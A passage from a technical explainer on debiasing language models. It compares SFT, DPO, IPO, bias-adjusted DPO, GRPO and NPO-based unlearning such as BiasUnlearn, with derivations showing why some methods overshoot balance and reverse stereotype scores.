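SFT can reduce bias sharply when each training example is a correct answer instead of a pair of competing sentences. Saito, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained three diffusion language models this way in *Beyond Model Weights*. These models start with an answer that is all blanks and fill it in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right.

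The questions came from Open-BBQ, a version of the BBQ bias test in which models write out their reasoning. Each question concerns two people from different groups. In one example, a grandson and a grandfather are trying to book a cab, and the question is who was uncomfortable using the phone. Half of the questions are ambiguous like this one, so the correct answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. In the other half, the text identifies the person. The researchers trained on 10,000 questions and tested on 10,000 others. SFT trained the model to output only the number of the correct option.

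On ambiguous questions, the bias score is the share of stereotypical answers minus the share of anti-stereotypical ones. After SFT, LLaDA-8B's score fell from 0.123 to 0.015, and its accuracy on these questions rose from 70.3% to 96.5%. Accuracy on the unambiguous questions also rose, from 94.2% to 96.5%, so the model had not simply learned to avoid naming anyone. SFT caused no significant loss on tests of mathematics, instruction following or general knowledge.

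The target is different here, so the plateau does not arise. For an ambiguous question, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct option a probability of 1, which leaves no probability for either person. Training therefore doesn't have to keep two answers balanced while making both more probable.

But when the model named one of the two people, its answer was still stereotypical roughly 71% of the time, as it was before training. This follows from the published figures, which imply that stereotypical answers fell from about 21% to 2.5% of all answers to ambiguous questions, and answers that went against the stereotype fell from about 9% to 1%. Nearly all of the fall in the bias score came from SFT teaching the model to name a person much less often when the text gave no reason to.

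The improvement was also uneven. The bias score fell from 0.465 to 0.118 for age and from 0.361 to 0.012 for socio-economic status, but only from 0.157 to 0.108 for religion. The religion scores are based on just 102 questions.

Another option is to add a term to the loss that acts directly on the gap. One term Saito and colleagues tried is the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of two group words. In the simplified model, this term, at a weight of 1, narrows the gap by 2η per step, whatever the two probabilities are. For the pair at 0.02 and 0.01, that is two hundred times as fast as balanced SFT. Another term, which compares the probabilities of several group words with an even split, worked better in their experiments. Combined with SFT, it lowered LLaDA-8B's average bias across categories from 0.030 to 0.001.

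*BiasEdit* also trains on the difference between the two sentences in a StereoSet pair. Its loss compares the model's probabilities for the two sentences in both directions, so neither sentence serves as the target. Llama3-8B's gender score fell from 72.25 to 49.18, which suggests that the pairs do not cause the plateau. However, LMS on the gender items also fell sharply, by 13.42 points.

### Choosing the mixture, learning rate and stopping point

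For SFT on sentence pairs, the safest starting ratio of stereotypes to anti-stereotypes is one to one. If the average gap on the monitoring pairs keeps shrinking while SS stays well above 50, the two halves of the data are probably cancelling each other, and a slightly higher share of anti-stereotypes may help. If the average gap falls below zero and keeps falling, the mixture is too one-sided. These checks have to be separate for each category. In the CDA run on Llama3-8B, for instance, profession was almost balanced while gender was still strongly biased.

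The learning rate is probably too low if the log-probabilities of the training sentences hardly rise. A rate that is too high tends to make SS jump up and down between checks, because each sentence alone pushes the gap much further than the pair does as a whole. Putting both sentences of a pair in the same batch lets those pushes cancel before the weights change. Rising perplexity on ordinary text also suggests that the rate is too high. A higher rate does not always reduce bias more. With a related training method, Saito and colleagues tried five learning rates from 0.000002 to 0.0002, and 0.00004 gave the least bias.

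Stopping too late on balanced pairs mainly risks memorisation. The typical sign is that the training sentences keep becoming more probable after the gaps on the monitoring pairs have stopped closing, often with LMS above its starting value. With a one-sided mixture, stopping too late also risks reversal, so training should stop when the monitoring score reaches 50, even though the loss is still falling. If SS is still moving towards 50 and perplexity is steady, it is too early to stop.

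## Direct preference optimisation, and why it can reverse the bias

The loss for supervised fine-tuning on balanced pairs is correctly lowest at a gap of zero, but it pushes the gap there only weakly. Direct preference optimisation pushes much harder, but its push hardly changes when the gap reaches zero.

### Where the loss comes from

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO to train models on human judgements of which of two replies is better, rather than to reduce stereotypes. The usual method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first trained a separate reward model to score replies. They then trained the language model to produce replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The setting β controls the strength of that penalty.

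Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward, the best model under this penalty multiplies each text's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Rearranging this formula shows that a text's reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its current probability to its reference probability, plus a constant that is the same for every reply to a given prompt.

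They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B as σ(reward of A − reward of B). Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The unknown constant cancels in the subtraction. For a pair in which the anti-stereotype is the preferred text, the DPO loss is

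L = −log σ( β log [p(anti)/p_ref(anti)] − β log [p(stereo)/p_ref(stereo)] )

where p_ref is the probability under the reference model.

Rearranging the four log-probabilities makes the formula much simpler. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, write the loss in terms of the difference between the two log-probabilities, now and in the reference model. In the terms used here, that comparison is the starting gap minus the current gap, or the shift:

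L = −log σ(β × shift)

The loss depends on the current gap only through the shift. A pair whose gap has fallen from 3 to 2 therefore has the same loss as one whose gap has fallen from 0 to −1, although the model still strongly favours the stereotypical sentence in the first pair and now favours the anti-stereotypical one in the second.

### The force on one pair

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

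−β × σ(−β × shift) × (gradient of log p(anti) − gradient of log p(stereo))

A training step moves the model's parameters against this gradient, which raises the probability of the anti-stereotype relative to the stereotype. The factor σ(−β × shift) is the pair's weight. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, whether its gap is 3 or −1.5, so DPO initially pushes as hard on pairs that already favour the anti-stereotype as on pairs that favour the stereotype.

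Rafailov and colleagues describe the weight as higher when the model's implied rewards rank the two texts in the wrong order. But those rewards measure how much each text's probability has changed from the reference model, so ranking the texts by reward can give a different order from ranking them by probability.

For a pair with a starting gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the figures are as follows.

| Current gap | Shift | Weight | Loss |
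|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.644 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.450 | 0.598 |
| −9 | 10 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| −29 | 30 | 0.047 | 0.049 |

When the stereotype and anti-stereotype are equally probable, the pair still has 95% of its original weight. Creating an equally strong bias in the other direction then lowers the loss almost as much as removing the original bias did. When the weight has fallen to about half its original value, the anti-stereotype is roughly 8,000 times as probable as the stereotype.

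In the simplified model from the discussion of SFT, with one-token continuations and freely adjustable logits, DPO raises the anti-stereotype's logit and lowers the stereotype's by the same amount. Each step therefore changes the gap by −2ηβ × σ(−β × shift). At β = 0.1, the first step changes it by −0.1η, which is ten times the change from balanced SFT for the pair with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. Once the two probabilities are equal, SFT stops changing the gap, but DPO still changes it by about −0.097η per step.

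### Why unanimous labels have no stopping point

The Bradley–Terry formula also determines where training would end if it ran for long enough. If several people label the same pair and some share of them choose the anti-stereotype, the loss is lowest when σ(β × shift) equals that share. In training data made from StereoSet, the anti-stereotype is always labelled as preferred, so the share is 1 and no finite shift minimises the loss.

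If the labels split evenly, the best shift for DPO is 0, so the model keeps its original bias, whereas SFT on an even mixture would close the gap. At β = 0.1, DPO would close a gap of 1 exactly if 52.5% of the labels favoured the anti-stereotype.

Even a modest majority in the preference data can cause a very large shift. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) showed this with simulated annotators who favoured replies signed with certain names. When two replies differed only in whether the name was black-coded or white-coded, the black-coded name won about two-thirds of the votes. At β = 0.1, the formula implies that this majority would eventually multiply the odds of that name by about 1,000. In the experiment, DPO raised a small model's probability of signing with a black-coded name from 0.52 to 0.99.

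This behaviour makes sense for DPO's original purpose. If one reply is better than another, there is no reason to stop pushing the model towards it once both are equally likely. Debiasing instead uses the preference label to push the model towards having no preference.

### From one pair to the stereotype score

All pairs start with the same weight, so to a first approximation DPO shifts them all by the same amount. In practice, some will move faster than others because they differ in length and in how much they depend on the same model weights. The table applies equal shifts to the ten gaps used earlier.

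| Shift | Resulting gaps | SS | Average size of a gap, ignoring sign | DPO weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, −0.6, −1.5 | 70 | 1.14 | 0.500 |
| 0.65 | 2.35, 1.35, 0.85, 0.35, 0.15, −0.15, −0.35, −0.85, −1.25, −2.15 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.484 |
| 1.2 | 1.8, 0.8, 0.3, −0.2, −0.4, −0.7, −0.9, −1.4, −1.8, −2.7 | 30 | 1.10 | 0.470 |
| 2.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −1, −1.5, −1.7, −2, −2.2, −2.7, −3.1, −4 | 10 | 1.92 | 0.438 |

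SS falls past 50, and this cannot be seen from the weight. At a shift of 2.5, the model's preferences are on average much stronger than before training, but mostly in the opposite direction. Once the shift exceeds 3, SS is 0 and cannot fall further, but the gaps continue to widen.

This derivation predicts the continued fall in Liu and colleagues' DPO curve for Llama3-8B. Unlearning can also reverse the bias, since most of Makovska and colleagues' Ukrainian models had an SS of 20 to 35 afterwards.

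### Why weakly biased categories reverse first

The categories that start closest to balance are the first to pass it. Llama3-8B's starting scores can give a rough idea of the size of this problem if we assume that the gaps in each category follow a bell curve, that all four curves are equally wide, and that DPO shifts them all equally. The table shows the SS for each category at three possible stopping points, estimated under these assumptions, and only the starting scores are measured.

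| Stopping point | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75 | 68 | 65 | 65 |
| Religion reaches balance | 62 | 54 | 51 | 50 |
| Overall SS reaches 50 | 59 | 51 | 47 | 47 |
| Gender reaches balance | 50 | 42 | 39 | 38 |

No row has all four categories at 50. Stopping when the overall score is perfect leaves a clear gender stereotype, partly hidden by slight reversals in race and religion. Continuing until gender is balanced leaves race and religion biased in the opposite direction, nearly as strongly as they were originally.

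The uneven training data probably make this worse, since gender needs the largest shift but has far fewer items than race. One could remove a category's pairs from the training data once its score reaches 50. That would end direct training on those pairs, but training on the remaining categories would still change the weights they all share.

The same problem exists within a category. A shift that balances the model's bias on race overall can leave one nationality strongly stereotyped and reverse the bias about another.

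### β, learning rate and the choice of checkpoint

A higher β makes the weight fall sooner, but does not necessarily prevent reversal. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in an experiment on writing positive film reviews. The table shows the effect of three of those values, and of a lower one, on a pair that starts with a gap of 1.

| β | Weight when the gap reaches zero | Shift at which the weight has halved |
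|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.498 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 11 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.22 |

At β = 5, hardly any force remains when this gap closes. But the force weakens after the same shift for every pair. When the force has halved, a pair that started at 3 is still at 2.78, which makes the stereotype 16 times as probable as the anti-stereotype. A pair that started at −0.2 has moved further from balance, to −0.42. A high β therefore slows all movement away from the reference model, including the movement needed to correct strong stereotypes.

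The effect of β also depends on the optimiser. Under plain gradient descent, the initial gradient is proportional to β, so a higher β makes training faster at first. Most researchers use Adam or a variant, which divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. This removes most of the initial difference in speed. It can also partly offset the later weakening of the gradients, because the updates do not shrink in proportion to the gradients.

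The learning rate and the number of steps together determine how far the gaps move. In the ten-pair example, SS is 50 only while the shift is between 0.5 and 0.8. If each step shifts the gaps by 0.01, the model is balanced between steps 50 and 80. Someone who measured SS every 100 steps would see it go from 70 to 30 and miss the balanced period. At ten times the learning rate, that period would last from step 5 to step 8. A lower learning rate makes it easier to stop in time, but the model still eventually moves past balance if training continues.

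A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Choosing the one with an SS nearest to 50 is simple, but with only 50 monitoring pairs per category, chance can easily decide the choice. The average gap is a useful second measure because it changes slightly whenever any pair's gap changes, while SS changes only when a pair's gap crosses zero. In the ten-pair example, the average gap starts at 0.68 and reaches zero while SS is 50. The chosen checkpoint then needs a final test on pairs that were not used to choose it.

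Neither SS nor the average gap shows how each probability has changed. If a stereotype and an anti-stereotype start at 0.02 and 0.01, the gap closes whether both become 0.02 or both become 0.001, and DPO's loss is the same in either case. If both sentences have become much less probable, a falling LMS or rising perplexity on ordinary text can reveal the damage.

### Identity preference optimisation: a fixed target

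Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's open-ended loss with one that has a definite minimum. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), they did so because, when one text always or almost always wins the comparison, DPO can fit the labels so closely that the penalty for leaving the reference model loses its effect. Stereotype pairs are an extreme case, since the anti-stereotype wins every time.

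In terms of the shift, the IPO loss is

L = (shift − 1/(2τ))²

where τ plays the same role as β. The loss rises on both sides of its minimum, so a pair that has moved too far gets pushed back. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, Azar and colleagues showed in a small artificial example that IPO could avoid the overfitting they saw with DPO.

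For the ten pairs, a target shift of 0.65 gives an SS of 50, which requires a τ of about 0.77. At τ = 0.1, the target shift is 5, which would push every gap below −1 and reduce the SS to 0. IPO therefore prevents reversal only if someone chooses τ to match the size of the bias.

Even a well-chosen τ sets the same target shift for every pair. The pair that starts at 3 ends at 2.35, with the stereotype still about ten times as probable, while the one at −1.5 ends at −2.15. Using the same τ for all categories would also leave the model stereotyped on gender when it is balanced on race and religion. IPO shares DPO's other weakness, since it controls the difference between the two log-probabilities but doesn't keep either close to its original value.

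The obvious correction is to give each pair its own target, equal to its starting gap. The starting gap then cancels out, and the loss becomes the square of the current gap. This loss is lowest when the gap is zero for every pair, corrects the most biased pairs most strongly, and needs no reference model. But it retains little of preference optimisation and is closer to *BiasEdit*'s loss and to the terms that Saito and colleagues added to SFT, which also compare the two probabilities directly. It would still need a safeguard for the model's other abilities.

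### Bias-Adjusted DPO: an offset for each attribute

Ferrara and colleagues offer a way to change the stopping point while keeping DPO's loss. Their main method, Bias-Adjusted DPO, is for biased labels. It adds a number inside σ that represents how strongly the annotators favour some attribute, such as a type of name, so that this number, rather than the model, can absorb their bias. In the experiment with simulated annotators, it removed 81 to 95% of the shift DPO had caused.

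This version would not remove a stereotype that a model learned in pretraining, because by default it keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the reference model.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to debiasing. After DPO had biased them, the models signed with a woman-coded name with a probability of 0.96 and a black-coded name with a probability of 0.99. Ferrara and colleagues then trained these models towards a probability of 0.5 for both, without human labels.

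The training pairs came from the biased models' own answers to 3,000 new prompts. The researchers changed the signatures to make pairs of answers that were identical except for the gender or race that the name suggested. Each pair appeared twice in the data, with a different version as the preferred text each time. Ordinary DPO would leave the model unchanged by such evenly split labels, but they also added a fixed offset, b, inside σ. The combined loss for the two orders is

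−log σ(u + b) − log σ(−u − b)

where u is β times the change in the log-odds of the name since the start of this training. The loss is lowest at u = −b, so the offset determines how far the model moves before the two forces cancel out.

The calculated offsets did not move the model far enough. After 1,000 training steps, the probabilities for one model were 0.736 and 0.753. The researchers tried two larger pairs of offsets and found a nearly linear relationship between the intended and actual changes, which they used to correct the offsets. Across three models, the corrected offsets brought the probability of a woman-coded name to 0.50 ± 0.07 and of a black-coded name to 0.47 ± 0.08 (95% intervals). They also reached other targets fairly accurately. With a target of 0.3, for instance, the two probabilities were 0.26 and 0.23. Answer length and judged quality hardly changed.

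The experiment concerned names in signatures, which are easier to balance than stereotypes because a name is easy to swap without changing anything else and a probability of one half is an obvious target. Even so, balanced probabilities did not produce balanced text. In one of the models, 69% of the signatures it wrote still had a name coded as a black woman's, because its output concentrated on a few names.

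For stereotype pairs, the equivalent would be to include each pair in both orders and set the offset to β times the average gap in a category. The ten-pair set would need an offset of about 0.068 at β = 0.1. Using a different offset for each category would address the unequal starting scores, but every pair within a category would still have the same target shift, as in IPO. The categories would also need to be corrected together. When Ferrara and colleagues adjusted for only one of the two attributes in their biased labels, the other bias remained and the first was only partly removed.

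### BiasDPO: neutral answers as the preferred text

*BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024), an early proposal for using DPO against social bias, avoided reversal in a different way, by mostly using neutral answers instead of anti-stereotypes as the preferred texts. One prompt asks the model to fill a blank with "he" or "she" in a sentence about a nurse. The preferred answer is that the nurse's gender is not specified, and the rejected answer is "she", on the grounds that nurses are usually women. Training too far on this pair would not teach the model that nurses are men.

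However, it could teach the model to say it cannot tell even when the text gives the answer. The best check is to include questions with a known answer, as Saito and colleagues did.

Allam wrote prompts about gender, race and religion, and used GPT-4 to help extend the set to more than 1,100 pairs. Allam then trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters and no earlier training against bias, for five epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.000001. Allam compared DPO with IPO and two other losses, at several values of β.

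IPO with β = 0.01 did best, raising accuracy on the BBQ bias test from 0.50 to 0.65. Lower values of β generally worked better than higher ones. In IPO, a β of 0.01 means a target shift of 50, so the force on a pair is still 98% of its initial value after a shift of 1. The target is so distant that IPO's advantage over DPO probably did not come from stopping near it. A low β suits these pairs because the training is meant to produce a strong preference for the neutral answer. The same setting on stereotype and anti-stereotype pairs would provide almost no protection against reversal.

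The other results were mixed. Toxicity fell from 0.17 to 0.11 on RealToxicityPrompts, which tests how a model continues text that may provoke offensive replies. On BOLD, another test of open-ended writing, overall toxicity fell from 0.020 to 0.018, but it rose from 0.047 to 0.061 for religion and slightly for race. Allam chose the loss and β by their BBQ results, so the improvement on BBQ is probably somewhat overstated. The study did not measure SS.

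### DPO, IPO and reinforcement learning in later comparisons

Two later studies used DPO or IPO as baselines for new methods. Like BiasDPO, they trained on pairs in which one answer should be strongly preferred to the other, so their results are better evidence about the general usefulness of these losses than about reversal on stereotype pairs.

In *C2PO*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 15,388 pairs of explanations for questions from BBQ and several other datasets. One explanation in each pair reasons from the facts, and the other relies on a stereotype or another misleading shortcut. They used separate items for testing. All the methods trained LoRA matrices on the models. The table gives results for Llama-2-13B-Chat and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The bias score adds up how far the error rates for different groups are from the overall rates, so lower is better.

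| Method | Llama: BBQ accuracy | Llama: BBQ bias | Llama: StereoSet accuracy | DeepSeek: BBQ accuracy | DeepSeek: BBQ bias | DeepSeek: StereoSet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.4 | 5.6 | 41.8 | 91.2 | 8.8 | 33.4 |
| IPO | 82.1 | 7.2 | 53.8 | 89.1 | 8.7 | 44.9 |
| CPO | 86.8 | 5.8 | 64.0 | 95.2 | 7.6 | 60.1 |
| C2PO | 97.5 | 3.6 | 67.2 | 99.3 | 1.7 | 60.1 |

Llama was far more accurate on BBQ with IPO than with DPO, but DeepSeek was slightly less accurate. CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) drops the reference model and adds an SFT term that raises the probability of the preferred text. Both models were more accurate with CPO than with DPO or IPO. This is consistent with the concern that DPO and IPO do nothing to keep the absolute probability of the preferred text high, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of the SFT term.

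The StereoSet column gives accuracy on a three-option multiple-choice version of the benchmark, so it is not comparable with SS. DPO's 33.4% on DeepSeek is about what random guessing would achieve.

Results for a smaller DeepSeek model show why an untrained baseline matters. Before training, the model had a BBQ bias score of 4.8 and a StereoSet accuracy of 60.1%. IPO raised the bias score to 9.1 and lowered the accuracy to 43.1%. A method that Feng and colleagues call BiasDPO did about as badly, but its loss contains a term that Allam's lacks, so this did not directly retest Allam's method.

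Under DPO's formula, training continues after the model ranks the two answers correctly. With a starting gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the weight at that point is 0.475, and it declines slowly afterwards. The formula therefore does not support Feng and colleagues' explanation of DPO's weakness, which is that training halts as soon as the ranking is correct.

Their own loss adds a penalty that disappears only when the preferred text is more likely than the rejected text by a set margin. At their settings, the average log-probability per token would have to differ by 10, a probability ratio of about 22,000 per token. Such a margin may be harmless when one explanation is right and the other is wrong, but on stereotype pairs it would reverse the bias even more strongly than DPO does.

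C2PO's comparison also included group robust preference optimisation (GRPO), a version of DPO that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. This GRPO is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, the reinforcement learning method with the same abbreviation.

In *BiasGRPO*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) tested the reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the model writes four answers and a small reward model scores them for bias. Training then favours the answers that score above the group's average. They compared it with PPO, an older method that scores one answer at a time and uses an additional model to estimate the expected score. They also tested a third method, which they label DPO but which was IPO.

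Their data consisted of 20,999 prompts, including an extended version of Allam's. IPO learned from fixed pairs of answers, whereas GRPO and PPO used only the prompts and the reward model. All three trained for three epochs. For BBQ, the table gives the percentage of ambiguous questions on which the model correctly said it could not tell. For the other two tests, it gives toxicity, so lower is better.

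| Model and test | Before training | IPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, BBQ | 27.50 | 28.23 | 29.96 | 31.23 |
| Phi-2, BOLD | 0.0293 | 0.0222 | 0.0268 | 0.0140 |
| Phi-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0282 | 0.0234 | 0.0262 | 0.0198 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BBQ | 48.69 | 48.27 | 48.65 | 47.15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, BOLD | 0.0169 | 0.0168 | 0.0168 | 0.0125 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.0368 | 0.0352 | 0.0379 | 0.0276 |

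GRPO gave the best results on all three tests for Phi-2 and produced the least toxic text with both models. But on Llama, every method lowered the BBQ score, and GRPO lowered it most. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few questions in BBQ's style for Llama to learn from.

IPO improved Phi-2's BBQ score by less than one percentage point, whereas Allam reported a 15-point gain for the same model and type of loss. The difference suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the training pairs and the test. It doesn't show that Allam's result was wrong, because the two studies used different data and ran BBQ differently.

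GRPO's advantage also depended on how many answers it compared. Phi-2's BBQ score rose only to 27.81 with two answers per prompt instead of four, and to 37.81 with eight, though comparing more answers means generating more text for every prompt. Online DPO, in which the model generates the pairs itself during training, reached 27.58, so training the model on its own answers was not enough to produce the improvement.

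Part of GRPO's lead on BBQ may come from the reward model, whose training sentences were drawn partly from BBQ. Like Feng and colleagues, Reddy and colleagues tested only ambiguous BBQ questions, so neither study shows whether the models became too likely to answer "I don't know". Neither study measured SS from sentence probabilities, so it is unclear whether reinforcement learning would stop any closer to balance than DPO. GRPO's reward has no built-in stopping point at balance either, because the least biased of several answers always scores above their average unless all the scores are equal.

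## Unlearning with a forgetting loss, and how it is kept near balance

Basic unlearning lowers a stereotype's probability directly, whereas DPO lowers it relative to that of an anti-stereotype. Researchers developed unlearning to make models forget private, copyrighted or dangerous text. The ideal result in that work is a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that text, called the forget set.

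Debiasing needs a different approach because a model learns stereotypes from a vast amount of ordinary text, and StereoSet's sentences can only stand in for what it should unlearn. The model also shouldn't forget those sentences completely, since the aim, as Liu and colleagues point out, is to even out probabilities rather than cut every link between a group and a word.

### Gradient ascent and why it collapses a model

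Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the SFT loss, so it minimises log p(stereo), where SFT on a stereotype would minimise −log p(stereo). The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that methods built on this idea are still the most direct and widely used approach to unlearning.

In the simplified model used earlier for SFT and DPO, each step of gradient ascent lowers the stereotype's logit by η × (1 − p(stereo)). This is 0.98η when the stereotype has a probability of 0.02 and 0.9999η when its probability has fallen to 0.0001, so the steps get slightly larger as the model forgets. SFT slows down as a text's probability approaches 1, but log p has no lower limit, so gradient ascent can keep lowering it indefinitely.

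It also does not stop at balance. For the pair with probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the first step changes the gap by −0.99η, and once the two sentences are equally probable, each step still changes the gap by −η.

A real model uses the same weights in every context, so continually lowering the probability of a few sentences damages its other outputs. *LUME* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, notes that gradient ascent can make a model produce nonsense for all inputs. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*, and demonstrate it on *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama-2-7B-chat model that had learned about all the authors, tried to make it forget some of them, and compared the result with a model trained only on the rest.

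When the task was to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent came closest to that comparison model at the sixth training step and then quickly got worse. Zhang and colleagues found that the best step varied from case to case without a clear pattern, which makes it hard to know when to stop.

Researchers often add a second term to the loss to limit the damage from unlearning. Gradient difference adds SFT on a retain set, and other versions penalise the model for moving away from its original predictions. These terms oppose the gradient of the forgetting loss but do not make it smaller.

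### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues weakened the force itself. They took the DPO loss and removed the preferred text, which leaves only the half that concerns the rejected one. For a stereotype, the resulting loss is

L = −(2/β) log σ( −β log [p(stereo)/p_ref(stereo)] )

This is negative preference optimisation (NPO). Its gradient is the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight. If the stereotype's log-probability has dropped by d since training began, the weight is

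2 / (1 + e^(βd))

The weight starts at 1, so NPO begins exactly as gradient ascent does. At β = 0.1, once the stereotype's log-probability has dropped by 10, the weight is 2/(1 + e), or 0.54. DPO's weight declines in the same proportion, but it depends on the change in the gap between two sentences' log-probabilities rather than on the drop in the stereotype's alone.

The table shows how much this slows training down, assuming that each step of gradient ascent lowers the log-probability by 0.1 and each step of NPO lowers it by 0.1 times the weight, with β = 0.1.

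| Drop in log-probability | NPO weight | Steps with gradient ascent | Steps with NPO (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 100 | 140 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 300 | 1,100 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 500 | 7,600 |

For a simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the starting model grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Their experiments were consistent with this: when the task was to forget 10% of *TOFU*, only NPO combined with SFT on a retain set meaningfully forgot the authors while keeping most of the model's other abilities.

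For a stereotype pair, however, the first row of the table matters most. If the anti-stereotype's probability stays the same, a gap of 1 closes after a drop of 1, when NPO still has 95% of its original force. NPO therefore greatly delays collapse but does very little to prevent reversal. A higher β makes the force fall sooner, with the same drawback as in DPO. As β approaches 0, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

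The drop is also summed over every token in the text. A 12-token text reaches a drop of 10 when the probability of each token, including those in harmless words such as "than boys", has fallen by a little more than half.

### How BiasUnlearn works

Liu and colleagues' method, BiasUnlearn, combines NPO with several controls. One training step goes as follows.

1. Take 4 texts from the forget set and 28 from the retain set.
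2. Calculate the NPO loss on the 4 forget texts, most of which are stereotypes.
3. Calculate the ordinary SFT loss on the 28 retain texts, which are anti-stereotypes.
4. Calculate a penalty for changes in the model's predictions on text that has nothing to do with stereotypes.
5. Add the three results with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and update the LoRA matrices.

During training, the monitoring items provide a stereotype score for each category. If a category's score falls below 50, its forget and retain sets are swapped. Training stops when every category's score is close enough to 50. Liu and colleagues describe this as scores "less than the threshold of 2", which presumably means within 2 points of 50.

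In ordinary unlearning, the retain set contains texts that the model should keep handling as before. Here it contains anti-stereotypes, which training makes more probable. The retention loss is therefore one-sided SFT, and it closes the gap as much as forgetting does. For the pair at 0.02 and 0.01, the first change in the gap in the simplified model is 0.4 × 0.99η from forgetting and 0.4 × 1.01η from retention, or 0.8η in total. At balance, the total is still about 0.79η if β is 0.1, so without further controls these two terms would reverse the bias, as DPO does.

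Retention also protects the words that both sentences share. Forgetting lowers the probability of "than boys" after "soft", while retention raises it after "determined". Because the contexts are similar, much of the effect on the shared words should cancel out, leaving a change mainly in the words that differ. DPO produces a similar cancellation by subtracting one sentence's log-probability from the other's.

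Because the retain batch is larger, training goes through the anti-stereotypes about seven times for each pass through the stereotypes. This does not make retention seven times as strong, because each loss is an average over its own batch. Liu and colleagues took the idea for the larger batch from earlier unlearning work that follows each forgetting step with several recovery steps.

As a first safeguard against reversal, Liu and colleagues also put a small portion of the anti-stereotypes into the forget set. If 10% of the forget texts are anti-stereotypes, forgetting pushes on the gap with about 80% of its former strength on average. This slows reversal, but only an equal mixture would cancel the push. They do not report the share they used.

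Swapping the sets is a much stronger control because it depends directly on the score. Suppose the gender score falls to 48 while the other three categories are still above 50. The gender anti-stereotypes become texts to forget and the gender stereotypes become texts to learn, so the gender score starts to rise again. The other categories continue as before, so the method handles categories that reach balance at different times.

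The push back can be slightly stronger than the original push. If the reference model stays the same, an anti-stereotype that has become more probable than at the start has an NPO weight above 1. If its log-probability has risen by 5, the weight is 1.24 at β = 0.1.

Swapping still responds only to SS, so it can leave a few very strong stereotypes in place.

### The direction of the KL penalty

The penalty on unrelated text uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. KL(P‖Q) averages the logarithm of P/Q over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities under P, so swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

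Suppose that the original model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and that unlearning reduces the less likely word's probability.

| Probability of the less likely word after unlearning | KL(original‖unlearned) | KL(unlearned‖original) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 0.000001 | 1.06 | 0.11 |

The penalty keeps growing as the word disappears if the original model comes first, but levels off if the unlearned model does. In the second case, the average gives almost no weight to a word that the unlearned model almost never uses.

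Liu and colleagues call their penalty forward KL and say it makes the unlearned model cover everything the original covers. That describes KL(original‖unlearned), but the formula in their paper is KL(unlearned‖original), usually called reverse KL. The explanation comes from *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), which uses forward KL for this reason. *TOFU* also puts the original model first, while Zhang and colleagues put the unlearned model first.

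The mismatch may be only a slip in notation, and the public code would show which version Liu and colleagues ran. Both orders give nearly the same value while the two models are similar, but the choice matters once the unlearned model starts giving very low probability to words the original model would use. The penalty is meant to prevent this damage, so a reimplementation should put the original model first.

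### Results on four models

The table shows BiasUnlearn's results on StereoSet. The starting scores are the same as in the comparison with counterfactual data augmentation.

| Model | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion | Overall, before → after | Change in LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 52.44 | 51.06 | 50.37 | 48.64 | 62.74 → 50.83 | −0.20 |
| GPT-2 Large | 53.90 | 52.79 | 48.17 | 47.49 | 64.26 → 50.62 | −0.26 |
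| Mistral-7B | 51.40 | 48.36 | 50.67 | 51.49 | 65.19 → 49.92 | −1.42 |
| Llama3-8B | 54.69 | 49.99 | 52.47 | 49.98 | 67.69 → 51.71 | −0.40 |

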